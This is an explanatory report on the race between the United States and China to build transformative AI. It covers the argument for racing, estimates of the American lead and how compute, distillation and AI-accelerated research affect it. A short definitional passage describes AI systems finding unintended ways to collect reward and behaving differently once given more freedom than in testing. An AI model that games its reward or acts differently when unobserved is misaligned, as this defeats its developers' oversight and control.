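# The race to transformative AI: who is likely to be first, and what to do about a hostile rival

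## The argument for racing and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build systems that might lead to it, and American officials now say their country must win. Many of the people doing this work think it is dangerous. A common reason for going fast anyway is that someone worse will otherwise build transformative AI first.

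Racing means speeding up development to reach transformative AI before a rival, and accepting less time for safety as a result. The argument for racing may be right, but it combines claims about technology, military power, other people's intentions and accidents, and a person can believe some of them without the rest.

The word "transformative" describes AI's effect on the world and leaves open what kind of machine produces it, while other terms describe ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, perhaps as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs. The boldest claims about world power concern superintelligence,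 though people often attach them to AGI. AGI could lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. If this happened fast enough, AI might advance from AGI to superintelligence in months, which writers in the field call an intelligence explosion.

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI. A lead is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. The leader can in principle spend some of those months on safety.

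Loss of control means an AI system acting against its makers' wishes in ways they cannot stop. This can happen without malice on the system's part. Developers train models partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but according to Rendall and colleagues, capable systems can find unintended ways to collect the reward, and the reward shapes what a system does without revealing why. A system that behaves well in testing may behave differently once it has more freedom to act. A safety-minded project is a developer that, at least by its own account, puts avoiding a loss-of-control catastrophe above winning the race.

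### How the argument developed

This worry predates the current AI industry. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) addressed a dispute over whether regulation could slow advanced AI. Some writers wanted such regulation, while enthusiasts replied that it would fail because jurisdictions compete, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. The paper examined how AI differs from the nuclear case.

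Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then worked out those differences. A country a few months behind in nuclear weapons or drones can still deter an attack with the weapons it has. A country a few months behind in an intelligence explosion might find itself many technological generations behind, which could let the leader safely disarm a nuclear power. The danger also comes earlier than it did with the bomb, because an AI project could cause a catastrophe during development. A treaty would be harder to verify too, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, not rare radioactive materials. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to agree. Their work included a simple game-theoretic model of the race, a subject Shulman returned to in a later paper that the Machine Intelligence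 Research Institute (MIRI) announced as *Racing to the Precipice*.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what the winner might gain. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as a lead, in technology and other areas, "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that for most of the following decade, people who talked about an AI race left it unclear whether they meant a race for domination or ordinary economic competition. The first meaning became prominent in 2024.

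Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did much to bring that about with the essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, is still the fullest statement of the case for racing. Aschenbrenner starts from the claim that superintelligence would act like billions of tireless scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates the effect of such a gap with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition whose technology was roughly 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, against an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast.

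Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy does not show that a nuclear-armed rival could be dominated. Aschenbrenner recognizes this and predicts that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage warheads, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. The case for total dominance depends on these conjectures about technology that does not exist.

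Aschenbrenner argues that the Chinese Communist Party could catch up by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms or finished models. If it won, he says, it could make its rule permanent, because robotic police and soldiers would obey one leader perfectly and no coup or uprising could succeed against them.

People who repeat the essay's argument tend to leave out the part about safety. Aschenbrenner thinks a close race is the most dangerous situation, because neither side could risk stopping to check its work. With a two-month lead there would be "no margin at all for safety"; with two years, the leader could give up six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were under control. The essay therefore recommends that the United States build a long lead, partly through speed but above all by securing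 its laboratories against theft, and offer China a deal once the outcome is clear. Aschenbrenner considers an earlier treaty fanciful, since either side could win by breaking it.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The Commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating from the Pentagon to give the project national priority. It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive domain and also surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, though the second condition describes superintelligence. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios in *US China commission pushes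 race to AGI* (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". The journalist Garrison Lovely objected, as Mateusz recounts, that the Commission had cited no evidence of a Chinese government plan to win decisive advantage through AGI. A year later, the first item in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) was a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions.

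Lobbyists have also used the argument. In FedScoop's *The next 24 months in AI could shape the next 100 years*, Doug Kelly, who runs the advocacy group American Edge Project, raised the prospect of a Chinese superintelligence. He then asked Congress to suspend state AI regulation for five to ten years and preserve fair-use copyright rules, although the original argument does not specifically support either measure.

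By September 2026, a short version of the argument for racing was the US government's stated position. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and added that the American defence budget would not help, according to The Straits Times article *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. His remarks appeared to be aimed at Americans who oppose data centres near their homes. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quoted him as saying "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

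Four days later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. President Donald Trump answered on September 13 that the United States was ahead and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) that he also said winning would itself help with the risks. A post the next day repeated the slogan in capitals, as Bolt (2026) reported in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*. These statements are good evidence of what the administration believes, or wants voters to believe, but they include no explanation of what winning would mean.

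### Which rival, and first at what

People who fear that someone worse will win have different someones in mind.

A malicious winner is one that wants to kill or extort. Aschenbrenner's example is North Korea, which already has a biological weapons programme and might put millions of superintelligent researchers to work on it. Such a group does not need to come first, because stealing a copy of the leading model a year later might be enough. Coming first therefore protects no one unless the leader also guards its models or uses its lead to build defences.

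A domineering winner is one that wants to rule. Being first could matter a great deal in this case, since the fear is that nobody could catch up afterwards. Who fits the description depends on one's point of view. According to NDTV Profit, Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, accuses Washington of seeking AI dominance and says China will never allow any country to achieve it. The domineering winner could also come from one's own side. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, names excessive power in the hands of one person or company as a major risk.

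A careless winner may have decent aims and still lose control of what it builds. Its values then make little difference, because the system isn't acting on anyone's values. Shulman and Armstrong expected a race to favour careless developers, because the powers with the most optimistic estimates of risk would be the most likely to take the lead. A safety-minded project that speeds up to beat a careless rival may become careless itself.

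A hostile actor is a group whose control of powerful AI would be much worse for others because the group is malicious or wants to dominate. A rival that is only careless is not hostile and calls for a different response. Sharing safety techniques with a careless rival makes everyone safer, but the same techniques may give a would-be dictator a more obedient tool for ruling.

"First" is just as ambiguous. It can mean first to build a system, first to put it to wide use, or first to turn it into power over others, and one country need not manage all three. The United States was the first to build and use an atomic bomb, in 1945, but its monopoly ended with the Soviet test of 1949 because keeping it would have required too many resources and lives. In AI, the lead in building and the lead in use are already somewhat separate. According to figures from *Fortune* cited by Kumari, Chinese open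 models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads last year on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while US companies remained months ahead in performance.

Aschenbrenner thinks the gap between developing AI and deploying it hardly matters for superintelligence, because the first such systems might disable an enemy's forces by hacking alone, before anyone had deployed them widely. The sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite reply that even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement, production and integration into practice. Trump's slogan depends on Aschenbrenner being right about this.

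### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument for racing runs as follows. "We" stands for whichever company or government is making it.

1. Someone will build transformative AI soon, whatever we do.
2. The first to build it will gain a lasting advantage.
3. A hostile winner would be much worse for the world than we would be.
4. Speeding up raises our chance of winning.
5. The added risk of an accident costs less than that better chance is worth.

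Mateusz divides the American version of the argument similarly and notes that debaters usually dispute the conclusion but assume the earlier steps. Each step has serious opponents.

The least contested premise is that someone will build transformative AI soon, though Mateusz acknowledged in 2025 that progress might stall. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that expected timelines have shortened quickly since then, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. The claim that someone will build it whatever we do is weaker. Shulman and Armstrong thought governments might agree to restrain development if they could find a way to verify compliance.

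The political scientist James Fearon disputes that the advantage would last. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any lead. Mateusz adds that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but could not impose its will on them.

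On September 15, 2026, a member of the House Financial Services Committee said it was not important who developed superintelligence first, and Bessent disagreed. The exchange appears in etnet's *【ＡＩ】貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* quotes Bessent as saying, "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". Bessent's answer is good if the winner controls the system, but the lawmaker has the stronger argument if nobody does.

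Critics of the claim that speeding up helps us win point to the rival's reaction. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the essay, describes its national-security story as performative, meaning that telling it makes the dangerous world it depicts more likely. Mateusz likewise warns that an American crash programme might set off the Chinese effort it was supposed to beat. A leader that speeds up can also speed up its rival if the rival steals its advances.

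Rendall and colleagues reject the claim that the risk of an accident is worth taking, because a race encourages both sides to cut corners on a technology that could escape human control. Shulman and Armstrong had already explained why the racers might disagree. An AI disaster would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of coming first would go mainly to the winner. A government can therefore find racing worthwhile for itself even when the risks to the world far outweigh the benefits.

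One can accept the first three premises and still decline to race, and Amodei comes close to doing so. In Kumari's account, Amodei regards a Chinese lead as a grave national security risk but still wants companies in democracies to pace their work, meaning to slow gains in capability without stopping them. On this view, how much they can slow down depends on how many months ahead the United States is, because Chinese projects could move ahead if they slowed by more than that.

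## Measuring who is ahead now

Published estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from zero to about nine months. Most of that spread comes from people measuring different things.

### Gaps in score and gaps in time

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A gap in score is the difference between two models' results at one moment. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two kinds of gap in time. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. The forward-looking gap, which is the actual lead, is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best. Measuring the forward-looking gap requires a prediction, so almost every published figure is backward-looking. The two gaps are equal only if both sides improve at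 the same speed.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. On Epoch's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

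Epoch's data show how differently the gap in score and the gap in time behave. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, so the backward-looking gap in time was five months. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap in score grew from about six points to almost eight, while the gap in time grew by three days.

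Epoch AI repeated this calculation for every day since 2023 and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 after 14 months, and it was never less than four months. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet beaten OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

A newer Epoch AI study found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this figure bears on China's lag, but most of the drop from the earlier estimate of seven months for China comes from a change of rule. The newer study counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least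 5 per cent of statistical resamples of the data. If Epoch had required a strictly higher score, the average would have been six months. Epoch's earlier open-weight study, which ran to October 2025, found a lag of three months, so the newer figure is a slight increase.

The gap in points also suggests a lag of about six months in early 2026. The frontier has risen by about 15 points a year on Epoch's index since April 2024, and at that rate 8 points take 6.4 months. A four-month lag would require a rise of 24 points a year, but the best released score rose at about 14 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The gap then narrowed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at five points on 1 September, or four months at 15 points a year. Mozilla also estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on how long a task, measured in human working time,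 a model can complete.

### Why Stanford calls the gap closed

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concludes that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed". It relies on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The report gives the difference as 2.7 per cent.

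That percentage means very little. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, in which only differences count. Adding 1,000 to every model's rating would change no prediction, but it would shrink the American lead to 1.6 per cent. The useful number is the 39-point difference, which gives the leader this chance of winning a comparison:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The American model wins about 56 comparisons in 100. For somebody choosing a chatbot, the gap has indeed more or less closed.

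The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a 39-point lead is roughly five months of progress. Stanford's figures are therefore compatible with Epoch's, and they appear to conflict only because a lead of several months is expressed as a percentage of an arbitrary number.

*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. The trend is informative, but nobody can convert the figure into a lead in months without knowing how fast the leader's score is rising.

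### The US government's tests

The American government's estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but weaker than the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at hacking and software tasks that require many steps.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. The percentages below are the share of tasks each model solved.

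| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning; not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
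| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek is well behind GPT-5.5 in CAISI's combined ratings, which weigh all its tests, though it appears to have nearly caught up in the first three rows. GPT-5.5 is rated 1,260 and DeepSeek 800. On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. That is far higher than Arena's 56 per cent. The difference may be partly because voters can't tell two models apart when a request is easy enough for both.

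CAISI has an interest in the answer, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda. The article also disputes CAISI's claim that the gap is widening, because an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady. That objection weakens the claim about the trend more than it weakens CAISI's eight-month estimate, since researchers outside government have found something similar. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The private figure deserves more weight because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

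The gap has shrunk, at least in hacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that two leading Chinese models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

### The rise and fall of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it beat both at building the visible parts of websites. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) expressed a common reaction. By mid-September Kimi K3 was ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released new models.

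A trailing developer ranks highest on the day it releases a model, then falls back until its next release. Rankings also don't show the size of the gap, since third place could mean being a week behind or half a year. Even on the day Kimi K3 was released, estimates of its lag depended on the index. Using Artificial Analysis's scores, scaling01 calculated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. A preliminary score on Epoch's index gave 4.4 to 5.3 months. Artificial Analysis gave 58 per cent of its weight to short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent, both strengths of Kimi K3. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, Kimi K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

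The same analysis includes a rare forward-looking estimate of when Chinese companies would match Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Extending the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, scaling01 expected them to match it 6.6 to 12.5 months after its release, with central estimates of just under nine months. This is considerably longer than the backward-looking gap because Anthropic had been improving faster than its Chinese rivals. The estimate extrapolates from a small number of models.

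A week after the launch, the British and American testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers ran few benchmarks and gave no estimate of the overall lag in months, but these results suggest that American models still lead.

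Much the same thing happened again in October, when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The newest estimate of the time lag is less dramatic. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. Three months is a small gap by historical standards, but the true figure is probably larger if private tests are still harder on open models than public ones.

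### What the scores miss

Once several models score close to 100 per cent on a benchmark, it can no longer show which is best, and a follower will appear to have caught up however far ahead the leader really is. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* therefore divides the past few years into eras and judges the models of each era by the tests that mattered then. Some benchmarks are also faulty. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine popular ones, which found that between 2 and 42 per cent of each benchmark's questions were invalid.

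Developers can also train models to do well on a particular test. Stanford HAI cites evidence that training on Arena-style data improves a model's results on Arena-style tests, so a high ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site. American companies do this too. Critics accused Meta of entering specially tuned versions of Llama 4, though Meta disputed the claims. But Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers optimize for public benchmarks more aggressively, which would make its own estimate of the gap too small.

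Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, creates a similar illusion. The copy may do well at whatever the original readily demonstrates and badly at everything else. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites Kimi K3's poor hacking results as support for the charge. The reasoning is that American companies block most requests for help with hacking, so a rival has little to copy. This is suggestive at best, since a model trained without distillation but with a focus on coding might show the same pattern.

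Unreleased models are the hardest to measure. Epoch dates models from their public release, but ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, which raises Epoch's average from seven months to nine. The adjustment is one writer's estimate, but the history of Mythos Preview makes it plausible. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to that model from 24 February 2026, while the public got Fable 5, which scores about the same, in June. For more than three months, a comparison of public models would have missed the best one. Unreleased models matter especially in this race because a company can use them to help build their successors.

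However, Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, a skill that directly speeds up AI research. A country that trails in general ability can therefore be level in a skill that helps it catch up.

Private tests and unreleased models suggest that the headline figures understate the gap, though recent public scores suggest that it has narrowed since the spring. As of late 2026, released Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind, and the true American lead is perhaps two months longer.

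### American companies are closer to each other

No single company has a large lead. In Stanford HAI's March 2026 figures, Anthropic had an Arena rating of 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. At those ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's in about 53 of 100 comparisons. A year earlier, the top four companies were 97 points apart.

Epoch AI's index also shows the leaders close together. In late April 2026 it had OpenAI's best model at 159.4, Google's at 156.6 and Anthropic's best public model at 156.2, with margins of error wide enough to make the order uncertain. A three-point lead amounts to between two and three months. Meta shows how quickly a company can catch up. Its Arena rating in March was 1,335, far below those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, but in April its new Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, ahead of every Chinese model. By November the leaders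 were even closer. Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index only at its most expensive setting, and one setting lower it tied with its rivals at 62, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

In the argument for racing, it therefore matters a great deal in practice whether "we" means a country or a company. The American government might be able to slow every domestic company by three months and still be ahead of China. A company that slowed down by itself for three months would probably lose its place to other American companies first.

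## Estimating who will arrive first

America's lead comes mostly from compute, and it will last only as long as that advantage does. China makes up part of the difference by learning from American models. AI is doing more and more of the AI research, which could widen or close the gap.

### What a compute advantage is worth

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading US companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates from how capability has risen with compute in the past that this advantage alone should put China 13 months behind. IFP thinks distillation shortens that lag by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured.

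Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. For an advantage of R times, the lead in months is

3.25 × log₂ R

where log₂ R is the number of doublings in R. A tenfold advantage is 3.3 doublings, or about 11 months. Because only doublings count, even large changes in compute move the lead slowly. If China doubled its compute while America's stayed the same, the 13 months would shrink to just under ten. The 6.5 months from distillation equal two doublings, so copying helps Chinese companies about as much as four times as many chips would. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* makes the same comparison.

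In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander gave compute more weight. He equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At those rates, a sixteenfold advantage would mean a lead of 14 to 29 months. China is far less than 29 months behind, so the upper figure can be right only if Chinese companies gain far more from American work than IFP thinks, or use their chips far better.

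The ratio of 16 depends on Chinese companies having access to American chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites IFP's estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, China's main chip designer, a ratio of at least 43. Chinese companies narrow this gap by buying American chips, smuggling them and, above all, renting them in other countries. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If China had to use only its own chips and the American advantage grew to fifty times, the formula would give a lead of about 18 months.

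### How much China gains by following

Following means making progress more cheaply by trailing a leader, and distillation is only one way to follow. ChinaTalk points out that frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and training environments (simulated tasks on which models practise), which sellers often offer to everyone at a much lower price a few months later. Followers also read published research, hear about promising methods and sometimes steal. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

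*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that this gives distillation too much credit, because copied answers mostly give a model a starting point. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the follower has to pay for that itself. But copying can replace some of this expensive work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model learned from 800,000 examples produced by the company's strongest model. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Because the model was small and learned from another model made by the same company, the experiment doesn't show how close a rival could get to the frontier by copying.

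Kimi K3 is harder to explain by copying. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought its results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis credited a small, very talented team and good research, and noted that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, however, argues that a steady lag of a few months looks like a cycle of copying and releasing. But a steady disadvantage in compute would also produce a steady lag. IFP's 6.5 months are best treated as a rough total for everything that helps China do better than its chips would predict.

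A country that follows the leader can stay close behind without having much chance of winning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a company with little compute to keep up: invent better methods faster than its richer rivals, reproduce their inventions, or learn from their models. Only inventing better methods faster can put it ahead, although catching up may make it easier to overtake the leader later.

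Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, appears to agree. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. Chinese media reported that he thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the original. The Information reported a different motive, to avoid angering the White House.

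It may also be getting harder for Chinese developers to keep up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

### When AI speeds up AI research

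If AI makes research faster, months stop being a reliable measure of a lead. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and then doubles its pace for a year. In that year it makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace. A follower still working at the old pace makes 12 months' worth, so the gap grows to 7 + 24 − 12 = 19 months of progress at the old pace. The gap would be smaller if the follower sped up too.

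| What the follower does that year | Gap afterwards, in ordinary progress | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | 19 months | 9.5 months |
| Stays exactly seven months behind by following | 14 months | 7 months |
| Doubles its own pace | 7 months | 3.5 months |

The last column shows the backward-looking gap, which is half the figure in the middle column because the leader now makes two months of ordinary progress each calendar month. Someone tracking this gap could report that China was still seven months behind even though the difference in capability had doubled.

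The best evidence of such a speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On 5 November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

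METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, though it was very uncertain about that share.

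Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and individuals can speed up far more than their company does. An earlier essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but raised overall progress by only 15 to 20 per cent. It explained that engineering is only part of the work, that researchers also need compute for their experiments, and that some progress comes from larger training runs and more data rather than better algorithms.

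METR's estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't determine how accurate it is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

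Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Both reports could be correct, because the companies have different models and may use them differently. DeepMind's position has since shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported.

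The forecast varies widely across METR's range. If China kept its old pace, a year of American progress at 1.3 times the old rate would widen a seven-month gap to about 11 months. At three times the old rate, the gap would grow to 31 months.

Measured by released models, though, China's lag has narrowed since the spring, and its developers may be speeding up too. The Chinese company MiniMax claims its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

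A possible explanation is that much of the acceleration is still inside Anthropic. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that faster progress is clearly visible only when unreleased models are included with the public ones. Chinese companies can't distil a model that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The longer the leader keeps its best models for its own research, the more the contest may resemble the first row of the table.

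*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, models what would happen if near-superintelligent AI gave a company a thousand times as much research talent, all of it as good as the best human researchers. Progress would become only 25 times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. If that is roughly right, automated research will help the side with more chips most.

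### Which country and which company

The AI Futures Project expects the United States to arrive first. In its scenario, China trails by three to six months through 2028 and never quite catches up, despite stealing both research secrets and finished models. But if the decisive period came in the 2030s instead, the group thinks China would be in a strong position, with more energy and a better chip industry.

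Its newer forecast of the date therefore favours the United States. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such AI could give the leading country the acceleration described above, though replacing researchers isn't the same as transforming the world.

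Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought in March 2025 that a lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic, even with very aggressive export controls (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic believes that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped distillation and evasion of the chip rules. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but IFP's estimate of a 13-month lead without distillation falls within the same range.

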